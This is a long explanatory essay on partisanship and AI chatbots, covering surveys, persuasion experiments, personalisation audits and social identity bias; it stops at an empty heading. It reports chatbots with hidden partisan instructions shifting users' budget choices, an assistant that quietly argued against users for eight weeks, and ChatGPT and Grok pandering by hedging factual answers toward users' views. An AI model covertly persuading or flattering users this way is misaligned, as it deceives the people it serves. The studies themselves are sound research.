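This is good evidence against the idea that Democrats embrace AI at work, or Republicans avoid it, because of their party, but it is weaker evidence about identity in general. Employers often decide which tools their staff use, so an accountant may use Copilot every day because the firm bought it. Party might have more influence on what people choose to use at home. Bloom and Makridis also left out people who had only ever called themselves independents, and defined AI broadly enough to include much more than chatbots.

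Republican and Democratic voters also differ little in whether they expect to use chatbots for political information. In May 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters how they would learn about that year's candidates. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 17% of those planning to vote Republican for Congress were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of those planning to vote Democratic. The difference by age was larger, with 21% of voters under 35 likely to use one and 8% of those over 65.

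### Choosing an assistant by its politics

Even if party doesn't affect whether people use AI, it could affect which assistant they pick. There is little public data on this. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT in early 2026, followed by Gemini (24%), Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%) and Claude (6%), but these figures aren't broken down by party. Pew asked half of its sample about Claude and the other half about Grok, so the survey can't show whether people use one instead of the other. A party breakdown for the smaller brands would also be imprecise, since 6% of half the sample is only about 150 Claude users.

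Some people treat their choice of AI assistant as political. The "QuitGPT" campaign urged people to give up ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's political ties. This is a familiar kind of consumer boycott, in which people show which side they are on by buying or refusing a product. It targets the company's conduct, and a boycotter might have no complaint about ChatGPT's answers. A Democrat who left ChatGPT for this reason could be giving up one of the assistants whose answers readers had placed furthest to the left.

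Pledges to join a boycott are a poor measure of how many people leave, because signing takes little effort and some people go back. Surveys could miss the departures too. If one in 20 ChatGPT users switched to Claude, and none of them had used it before, ChatGPT's share of adults would fall from 44% to about 42% and Claude's would rise from 6% to about 8%. Pew's margin of error for the full sample is 1.6 points, so the fall would be hard to distinguish from chance, even though millions of people had switched.

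Anthropic's dispute with the government may have attracted people to its brand. Slingshot Strategies reports that respondents across party lines praised Anthropic's refusal, and that some respondents saw the government's later blacklisting of the company as proof that Anthropic had been right. One 79-year-old woman said she would "be more interested in using Claude because of their ethics". A 27-year-old man called OpenAI's people "traitors to humanity" and thought Anthropic deserved a medal.

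However, Slingshot quotes praise for Anthropic only from Democrats, and its published summary doesn't say how many Republicans agreed with them. Respondents who became more interested in using Claude also may not have gone on to use it. The comments show that an assistant's maker can become part of its appeal, at least for people who follow news about the company.

A brand can only express someone's politics if other people know what it stands for. Under social identity theory, we would expect party loyalty to an assistant to grow as its associations become better known. Grok is probably the clearest current example, because nearly everyone has an opinion about Musk. Most of Slingshot's respondents had little to say about the other companies, so someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude may be sending a signal that few of their friends would understand.

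### How the question changes the answer

Surveys about AI and politics can give very different results depending on what they ask and whom they ask. For example, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) estimates that 8% of American adults use AI for election information, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 people in mid-October. The National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center have put the share of Americans at 40%.

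Differences in question wording alone can produce the wide range in estimates of how many adults use chatbots for political information. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 56% of adults never use them for this purpose, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) adds that Pew's figure rises to 15% among chatbot users, since only about half of adults use chatbots.

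| Source | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Van Green, October 2026 | They are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% of adults |
| *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* | The same | 15% of chatbot users |
| Caucus AI, May 2026 | They are likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% of registered voters |
| Verasight, April 2026 | They use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, however rarely | Up to 44% of adults |

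Politics is a broader topic than the 2026 elections, so a person who once asked ChatGPT how a filibuster works could count toward the last figure but not the first. The third figure is a prediction, and people don't always do what they expect to do. Change Research also recruited respondents through digital ads and text messages and surveyed them all online, which could overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology.

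The answer options also affect the results. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% of adults said they often got news from chatbots, 7% said sometimes and 16% said rarely. The total is 9% or 25%, depending on whether "rarely" counts. When Pew later offered only yes or no, 13% said yes, so some people who very occasionally get news this way probably answered no.

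The 8% also used chatbots for very different purposes. Of that group, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere, but only 40%, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. In Verasight's 2026 survey, 63% of people were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide on a candidate.

Wording can also create or hide a party difference. Gallup asked workers how likely it was that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years, and in Bloom and Makridis's analysis, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans said it was somewhat or very likely. Annenberg asked employed people whether they were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, and 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans said yes. The later date of the Annenberg survey or its mention of hours may explain some of this difference. But asking about worry probably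 also picks up people's general feelings about AI and the state of the country, while asking for a prediction makes them think about their own job. The question about worry is more relevant to whether AI has become a marker of party identity, but less useful for measuring what people believe will happen.

The same applies to confidence in regulation. In Pew's February 2026 survey, only 25% of adults had at least some confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. The Washington Times (2026) cites another Pew question, on which 44% had a lot or some trust in the country to regulate AI well. Respondents may be more likely to think of a particular president when asked about "the government" than when asked about "the country". Even so, the parties also differed on the second question, as 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats expressed trust.

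### Why the results may not carry over to other countries

All these surveys are American, and comparable polls from other countries are hard to find. The American pattern may depend on Trump's relationship with the companies, and it is easy to measure because the US has only two large parties. In countries with more parties, people could see a chatbot as biased against them without thinking it leans left or right.

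Researchers in Denmark built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a political questionnaire, then asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The University of Copenhagen reports that the chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never recommended the Conservative People's Party, the centre-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

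This was a test of chatbots, so it doesn't show what Danes think of them, but it does suggest what a Danish survey should ask. A question about left and right might miss the complaint of a Venstre supporter who sees chatbots recommending a rival on her own side of politics. And because the best-known assistants come from American companies, she might care more that they are foreign than which American party their owners support.

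## What happens to trust and persuasion when an assistant seems partisan

Most Americans don't seem to have a strong opinion about which party ChatGPT favours. This could change as politicians take up the subject, for example in President Trump's attacks on "woke AI". Surveys can't show what people would do if they came to believe that an assistant was on the other side. Experimenters can test this by giving some people a reason to believe it just before a conversation.

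### Three warnings and a blank screen

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) took this approach in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. To find a mistaken belief that each participant held, they first asked people to choose between a common misconception and the view of most academic economists on six economic topics. People then rated from 0 to 4 how strongly they agreed with their choice. One misconception was that tax cuts pay for themselves. Another was that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer job for citizens. Of everyone who answered, 93% held at least one of the six misconceptions.

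Each participant then discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The model had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up. Before they began, participants saw one of four screens:

- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- The "undirected" group read that no AI system is perfectly neutral, but that companies train these systems on diverse material and try to reduce bias.
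- The "light" group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party's views, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a conservative one.
- The "heavy" group read a similar warning, along with true facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him pictured with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him pictured with Trump.

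Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the misconception again, and anyone who had switched to the economists' statement counted as 0. This is how far agreement fell in each group (the undirected figure comes from the preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*):

| Screen | Fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | |
| Undirected warning | 1.17 | 2% (not significant) |
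| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Heavy warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The heavy warning made the fall 0.34 points, or 28%, smaller (0.86 instead of 1.20). The true reduction could plausibly be 16% to 40% for the heavy warning and 9% to 35% for the light one. These ranges overlap, so the material about Altman may have added nothing. Among people who had strongly agreed with their misconception, 34% of the control group gave it up completely, compared with 22% after the heavy warning.

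The heavy warning also lowered people's trust in chatbots to give reliable information, but only by 0.10 standard deviations. It lowered their willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions by 0.20 and their ratings of how persuasive it had been by 0.31. The warning apparently affected how people judged their conversation with ChatGPT more than how they judged chatbots in general.

Even after the heavy warning, ChatGPT was 72% as persuasive as it was without one (0.86 / 1.20). Some participants may not have taken the warning in, since between a fifth and a quarter couldn't correctly say afterwards which bias, if any, the screen had mentioned. But they are unlikely to account for most of the remaining persuasion.

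### Ignoring, dismissing or arguing

DiGiuseppe and Robison considered three explanations before running the experiment. People might decide that a biased source isn't worth listening to and stop making an effort. They might pay attention but dismiss its evidence, or they might argue with it. The first is a mental shortcut about credibility and doesn't require party loyalty. DiGiuseppe and Robison link the other two to party identity, because a challenge from the other side gives people a reason to defend their own.

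The researchers measured effort by the number of words people wrote. To test the other two explanations, they showed a language model pairs of transcripts and asked which person was more argumentative, or more dismissive. The model compared each of the 2,010 usable transcripts with others about 60 times per trait, and the results gave every participant a score, much as wins and losses give chess players a rating.

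People wrote and argued more after the heavy warning. They did not become detectably more dismissive, although that measure was less reliable. This is good evidence that people didn't just stop paying attention, and DiGiuseppe and Robison think it fits best with partisans reasoning their way back to what their side believes.

However, people can argue with a source for reasons unrelated to party. Someone who learns that a salesman works on commission will probably ask harder questions. Arguing may also be a result of not being persuaded rather than its cause, since a person who still disagrees after the first round has more to object to in the second. DiGiuseppe and Robison also report the extra arguing only for the heavy warning, though the light one reduced persuasion almost as much. So I doubt arguing is the whole explanation.

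### Does the effect come from party loyalty?

The warnings' effect was not detectably larger among strong partisans, or among people who scored high on a measure of partisan hostility, which asked, for instance, whether they would stop spending time with a friend who turned out to support the other party. If people resisted ChatGPT out of loyalty to their party, the effect should have been largest in these groups.

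This counts only weakly against an identity explanation. If half the participants were strong partisans, the estimated difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 0.22 standard deviations, as large as the heavy warning's whole effect. The experiment might well have missed the difference even if the warning had affected strong partisans three times as much as everyone else (0.33 against 0.11 standard deviations). In the older research on groups, strength of identification also predicts bias poorly.

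The warnings about ChatGPT's partisan lean also reduced persuasion among people whose misconception clashed with their own party's position, which is more puzzling. For example, a Republican who believes in rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left, then see it argue that rent control is bad for affordable housing, which is a conservative argument. If she weighs the source's credibility carefully, the warning should make this argument more convincing, because a left-leaning source has no obvious reason to invent it. If she is defending her party's positions, she has no reason to cling to a belief her party rejects, so the warning should do little to protect it. People seem to have reacted more crudely than either explanation suggests, by resisting whatever came from a source they associated with the other side.

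That resistance could come from group loyalty, but suspicion alone seems to be enough to cause it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that didn't mention parties. Participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Also telling some participants in the second experiment which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

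The percentages make the effect sound larger than it was in absolute terms. On 100-point scales, the general warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, and the second figure just missed statistical significance. The 48% isn't directly comparable to DiGiuseppe and Robison's 28% because the studies used different topics and measures. Still, a warning can reduce persuasion without mentioning a political party.

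DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected warning didn't mention parties either, and it had almost no effect, probably because it was mostly reassuring. Participants read about diverse training data and efforts to reduce bias, which gave them little reason to suspect that ChatGPT would try to mislead them. Warnings seem to work when they give people a reason to suspect this, and a lean toward the other party is only one such reason.

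Party may make more difference to how far the distrust spreads. Orchinik and Rand's warnings lowered trust in generative AI by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning had a small but clear effect on trust in chatbots. The comparison is tentative because these were separate experiments.

Research on human sources also suggests that party matters more in some circumstances than in others. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite studies in which policy information persuaded people just as well when it conflicted with signals from their own party. But in an experiment by Jin Woo Kim, information about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, moved opinion by 6 percentage points under ordinary conditions and by only 3 when Kim first strengthened people's party identities and then presented the information rudely. Self-categorisation theory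 would predict that party has a bigger effect when people have it in mind, but the rudeness could also explain the result.

People may accept political arguments more readily from a source that isn't human than from one outside their party. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about policies moved people's views by almost 10 points out of 100. People who saw an AI label moved about 1 point less than those who saw a human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

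### Bias that nobody mentions

Users of a real assistant rarely get a warning. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which the chatbot had hidden partisan instructions, tested what happens without one (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*). The 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, and knew only that they would be using AI language models.

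In one task, participants asked the model about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative model became more supportive than Democrats who used the neutral one. Their odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high. Republicans who used the liberal model became less supportive of these topics.

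The other task was to divide a city's spare funds between four services, get the model's feedback and then decide again. This is how many percentage points each service gained or lost when people used a model from the other side:

| Service | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
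| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 (not significant) |

Members of both parties moved money toward the other side's priorities. Almost half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, so many of them treated it more like a colleague than a search engine. The bias may also have been hard to spot because all three models used similar persuasive techniques. They differed in what they emphasised, and the conservative model brought up citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices.

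On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral model had already moved people in both parties in a liberal direction. Ordinary answers may have a similar effect. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which people who read a chatbot's default summaries of historical events expressed more liberal opinions afterwards than people who read Wikipedia's. An assistant may therefore influence people politically without anyone intending it to.

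### Does noticing the bias protect people?

Party loyalty may not protect people from a partisan assistant's influence, even when they notice the bias. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, participants weren't told about any bias, and they moved even toward the other party. About 54% of those who used a biased model said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, but they had moved about as much as those who didn't notice. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants, who were told about a bias, became harder to persuade.

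This test is weak because the groups were small and people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. Those who noticed may have had the most blatantly biased conversations, which would hide any protection that noticing gave them. They may also have noticed only when asked about it at the end, whereas a warning comes before the first argument, when people still have time to prepare.

Some people do seem to resist without a warning. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot that was neutral or framed the same facts to favour either a cut or an increase. Overall, people moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. But about a third of the conservatives whose chatbot favoured cuts, and over half of the liberals whose chatbot favoured an increase, held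 their original position more strongly afterwards.

Wise and colleagues call their study exploratory, and about a third of the people they recruited dropped out or didn't complete enough of the conversation. If the result holds, familiarity with the topic could explain why it differs from the result of Fisher and colleagues' first task. Most people know where their side stands on military spending, so they can recognise an opponent's argument without a label, but few know where it stands on covenant marriage. The budget task fits this explanation less well because education and veterans are familiar subjects, though dividing an imaginary city's money may not have felt like giving up a political position.

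The best evidence that people can notice bias and still change their minds comes from a much larger experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

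The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The open conversation changed people's opinions even though they rated that chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased, and 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them, than a chatbot that discussed autumn.

Universal basic income isn't a strongly partisan issue, though, and participants didn't learn that the chatbot sided with the other party. The experiment shows that noticing an attempt at persuasion gives people little protection by itself, but noticing that the persuader is an opposing partisan could have a different effect. Together with the 72% of persuasion that remained after DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning, the experiment suggests that loyalty gives people some protection at best.

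Velez and colleagues' results also suggest that a biased model has less opportunity to influence people unnoticed in ordinary use than in Fisher and colleagues' study, which had people discuss the topic on which the model was biased. Four in ten of the people Velez and colleagues assigned to the quiet persuader never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. When it did mention basic income, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A general political lean would affect many more answers than a position on one issue, so it could have more influence, but it would also be easier for outsiders to detect.

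Even users of the quiet version rated their assistant as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary version rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much. A company whose assistant seems partisan might therefore lose users before the assistant becomes much less persuasive to those who stay.

Several of these experiments used models that are now old. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, largely because they supplied more information more quickly. Warnings may still work against newer models, since Orchinik and Rand's second experiment used Grok 4.5 and found results consistent with those from GPT-4.1.

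### Trust in answers that agree or stay in the middle

People can also lose trust in a chatbot because of what it writes, even without a warning or an attempt to persuade them. In *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), 66 liberal and conservative Americans read screenshots of answers about subjects such as abortion and gun laws. The answers came from versions of ChatGPT told to respond as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, but participants couldn't see those instructions.

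Answers that opposed the reader's politics scored 4.6 out of 7 for trust in the chatbot's competence and 4.3 for trust in its morals. Answers that matched the reader's politics scored about 0.55 points higher on competence and 0.97 higher on morals. Moderate answers did about as well, scoring 0.56 and 0.85 points higher than opposing answers. Adding citations made no significant difference, perhaps because people who distrust an answer also distrust the sources it cites.

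The study did not require anyone to change their mind, and 66 people are too few to rule out that readers modestly preferred answers they agreed with over moderate ones. Readers may also have rated the opposing answers lower because they thought the answers were wrong, rather than because they saw the chatbot as belonging to the other side. But the result for moderate answers has some support from other research. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots that gave several viewpoints could win the trust of people with varied ideological backgrounds.

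DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't tell any participants that ChatGPT was biased in favour of their own party. Doing so would help to separate the effects of credibility from those of loyalty. Learning that ChatGPT leans their way should make people more sceptical when it agrees with them if they simply discount biased sources, but less sceptical if they are loyal to their side. Chatbots with an announced party come close to this test, but they differ from an assistant that users merely believe is on their side.

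## Assistants that lean toward the user's own side

DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT favoured the other party. An assistant may instead favour the user's own side if it personalises its answers, adjusting them to what it knows or infers about the user. Most people would be glad if an assistant remembered that they were vegetarian. But someone who often complains to it about gun control also reveals something about how they vote, and this could affect its answers about an election.

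### How a user's politics can get into the answers

In the simplest case, the assistant is told the user's politics. Lazovich (2023), in *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation, then asked factual questions about public figures and organisations, and found that the answers differed by affiliation. The pattern extends beyond the United States. La Banca reports for the news agency Agência FAPESP that researchers in Brazil also found that models tended to mirror users' political views when told what they were.

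Users can also reveal their politics without naming a party. ChatGPT has custom instructions, where people can describe themselves, and a memory that saves details from their chats. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested both features by posing as a Republican and a Democrat who gave only their views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes.

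ChatGPT's memory was hard to predict. It saved nothing from the bare statements, even when they were repeated up to ten times. After eight messages about abortion from the "Democrat", it saved a note that the user "strongly supports abortion rights", and then immediately saved the sentence "I support DEI programs". It saved nothing from the "Republican" after eleven messages in favour of gun rights.

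Karadal and Keküllüoğlu then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers to the Republican account used words like "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democrat account used "democracy" and "global" more. With custom instructions, the Democrat account's answers most resembled those given to an account that had expressed no views, which fits the left lean that readers see in ChatGPT's default answers.

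Real users signal their politics much less clearly. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The researchers then used two models to infer each student's politics from the chats. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

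The students also read explanations of ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, that the models wrote with and without access to the students' chats. They rated how close each explanation was to their own views, from 1 to 4. On average, access made no significant difference to the ratings. But the better a model had guessed a student's politics, the closer the student rated its explanations to their own views. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess raised the rating by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

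An assistant's memory can also affect whether it takes the user's side in a personal quarrel. Jain and colleagues adapted ten stories from an online forum whose readers had judged the storyteller in the wrong. Without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the storyteller 30% of the time. Giving it a summary of a student's chats raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The same kind of summary made no significant difference to GPT-5.1. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the user, so at least part of the effect doesn't depend on who the user is.

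### Separating memory from chance

The students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs. Personalisation may explain little of this, because a chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, and two explanations written without any chats might have differed about as often.

Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project dealt with this problem by asking every question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the project's audit of 160 Americans' own ChatGPT accounts in the last four days before the midterm elections. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the questions, which covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas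 if the cost of living matters most.

Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which answers had used memory. The researchers took the average gap between answers with different memory settings and subtracted the average gap between answers with the same setting. These invented scores show why that matters:

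| | Memory on | Memory off | Average gap, different settings | Average gap, same setting | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only chance | 0, 0 | 0, +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Memory matters | −1, −1 | 0, +1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A researcher who collected only one answer per setting could have gotten the 0 and the +1 in the first row and concluded that memory had shifted the answer by a full point. The second answer in each setting shows that ChatGPT's answers vary that much even when the setting stays the same.

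In the real data, turning memory on widened the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. In a separate comparison, turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. This shift is small, equivalent to about one answer in 12 moving by a full point while the rest stay the same.

Some individual answers changed much more. A Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy got a neutral answer (0) without memory, but with memory the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. An Ohio Republican who cared most about drug prices got an answer that scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. By the AI judges' scores, leaning toward the Republican user made the answer more balanced.

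The judges found outright endorsements in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came when memory was on, but two cases are too few to show that memory makes endorsements more likely. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources ChatGPT cited, and think the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

The project warns that these preliminary numbers may change. Relying on AI judges is also a weakness, because models predicted readers' judgements poorly in Westwood and colleagues' study. A 0.1-point shift in the judges' ratings could seem larger or smaller to a human reader.

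The true effect of personalisation might be larger than the audit's estimate. First, turning memory off doesn't make a user anonymous, since ChatGPT can often still see their full name and rough location. Second, the average includes people whose past chats may contain nothing about politics. If ChatGPT had useful clues about only half the participants and moved only their answers, the shift for that half would be 0.20 standard deviations.

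### Arguing with ChatGPT and Grok

The Princeton researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the wording held no clues about who was asking. In ordinary use, people often argue for what they believe. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-4o and Grok respond to such arguments, using a third AI model to play the users. This model took on five political personas, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, and three tones (cranky, curious and affirming). Each of the 15 combinations ran 100 times. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but they argued for their side on immigration, elections and vaccines.

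According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. One measure was whether the simulated user ended the chat with a codeword meaning it had convinced the chatbot. The simulated users rarely gave up their positions, so most of the convergence seems to have come from the chatbots changing theirs.

However, agreement isn't always pandering. One of the populist's goals was to argue that people have a right to question official medical claims, and one of the mainstream liberal's was to argue that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety. A chatbot could agree with both claims without changing its position.

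Bisbee and colleagues got better evidence by asking the same questions at the end of every session. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a clear "no" to centrists and liberals more than 85% of the time, but to the most conservative persona only about 60–70% of the time. The other answers typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT's answers on whether vaccines do more harm than good, and on the main cause of global warming, hardly varied with the user's politics. It apparently adjusted its answers to the user where it could hedge without saying something plainly false.

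The chatbots also adjusted their recommendations in ways that resemble stereotypes. The most liberal persona received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations for health-food restaurants, compared with 20% if they had been split evenly among the five personas. The same persona received 98% of Grok's recommendations of the left-wing writer Naomi Klein. These suggestions may reflect what the chatbot associates with a user's group rather than what the user likes.

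The two audits measured different things, so their effects are hard to compare. As a rough guide, a fall from 85% to 65% in clear denials of illegal voting is nearly half a standard deviation. If memory moves a Democrat's and a Republican's answers 0.10 standard deviations each in opposite directions, the gap between them is 0.20, less than half as large. However, of the three questions, illegal voting was the one on which ChatGPT adjusted its answers most.

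The Princeton audit is much more realistic, since it used real accounts and their histories. Bisbee and colleagues simulated users who expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, and they call their estimates a ceiling. The effect of personalisation on someone who argues about politics with ChatGPT probably lies between the two studies' findings.

Bisbee and colleagues also checked for a similar pattern in 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with older versions of ChatGPT. They excluded chats in which the user asked for a particular political perspective. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (only conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant"). When the user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. Repeating someone's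 words can simply be a way of staying on the subject, so this is stronger evidence that ChatGPT adopts users' language than that it takes their side.

### Can an ally also be a moderating influence?

A Financial Times analysis seems to point the other way. In "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite" (28 March 2026), excerpted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the data journalist John Burn-Murdoch argues that AI may counteract social media's polarising effect. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he had chatbots discuss 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users, half of whom had political views based on those of real Americans. Grok nudged users toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the centre-left. On average, the conversations moved hardliners on both sides toward the middle, even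 when the chatbot had information about their politics.

The analysis used simulated users, not real people, and even the simulated users may not have changed their minds. In a critique for UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of their starting position plus 20% of the chatbot's. By this formula, any chatbot less extreme than a hardliner will make the hardliner more moderate. Burn-Murdoch based the 20% on research into how much chatbots can persuade people, but Rosen-Birch objects that the models in that research were told to persuade. He also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring chatbots' tendency to agree with users. This second criticism seems unfair if half of the conversations tested what happens when the chatbot knows the user's views.

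The analysis provides evidence that chatbots don't fully adopt a hardliner's position, but this is compatible with personalisation. Suppose that 0 is far left, 10 is far right, and a user who starts at 10 gives the chatbot's answer a weight of 20%. An answer of 6 would move the user to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If personalisation shifts the answer to 8, the user ends up at 9.6. The personalised answer still moves the user toward the centre, but only half as far.

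The result could be different for someone less extreme. By the same formula, a user who starts at 7 would move to 6.8 after an answer at 6, but to 7.2 after an answer at 8. A chatbot that treats every conservative as a typical conservative could therefore make moderates more partisan and hardliners less partisan. Neither *AI Pandering* nor the Princeton audit measured whether users' opinions changed, so it isn't clear whether this happens.

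### "We" and "they"

A user might also see an assistant as an ally because it writes "we". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, studied this kind of language in 77 models. They generated 2,000 sentences per model that began with "We are" or "They are", and used another program to classify each one as positive, neutral or negative. They also looked for such sentences in ordinary web text and in two collections of real chats, one of which was WildChat. The figures for the chats come from Iyer (2024), in *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias*:

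| Source of the sentences | Higher odds that "We are" is positive | Higher odds that "They are" is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models completing a bare "We are" or "They are" | 93% | 115% |
| People's writing on the web | 68% | 70% |
| Models in real chats | 80% | 57% |
| Users in real chats | 86% | 158% |

The 93% figure is an increase in odds, so it doesn't mean that nearly twice as many sentences were positive. If 30% of "They are" sentences were positive, odds 93% higher would mean that about 45% of "We are" sentences were.

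In the chats, users were more negative about "them" than the models were. Hu and colleagues' 2023 preprint reports that users' odds of being negative were 120% higher in one collection and 208% higher in the other. A model that mirrors its users could therefore pick up a lot of hostility. Models trained to follow instructions or to suit people's preferences generally showed less of the bias. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found similar differences between "us" and "them" in Chinese, and instruction training often reduced the difference in sentiment there too.

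None of this shows that a model belongs to a group. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* explains that models are trained to predict the next words in text that people wrote. People often write "we are" about a group they like or want to promote, so a model tends to continue the sentence positively.

The "we" in these sentences doesn't refer to the model, either. One version of GPT-2 wrote "We are a group of talented young people", and another model, BLOOM, apologised for an inconvenience as a customer service department would. Some of the models' sentences in the real chats were probably drafts users had asked for, such as a company's description of itself.

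Hu and colleagues' other experiments show that further training can easily change which group a model treats as "we". After training on Republicans' social media posts, a small GPT-2 model wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America". After training on Democrats' posts, the same model wrote "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters". Across the models they trained on partisan posts, the odds of a negative sentence were 550% higher for "They are" than for "We are", compared with 83% higher before this training. When they removed positive sentences about "us" and negative ones about "them" from the posts, GPT-2's bias stayed at or below its original level.

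Tajfel and Turner's definition of a group requires people to see themselves as members. The sentences reflect which words occur together in a model's training text, and would look the same whether or not the model had any conception of itself. They could still affect users. If ChatGPT tells a Democrat what "we" need to do about voting rights, she may feel that it's on her side.

### Whether users notice

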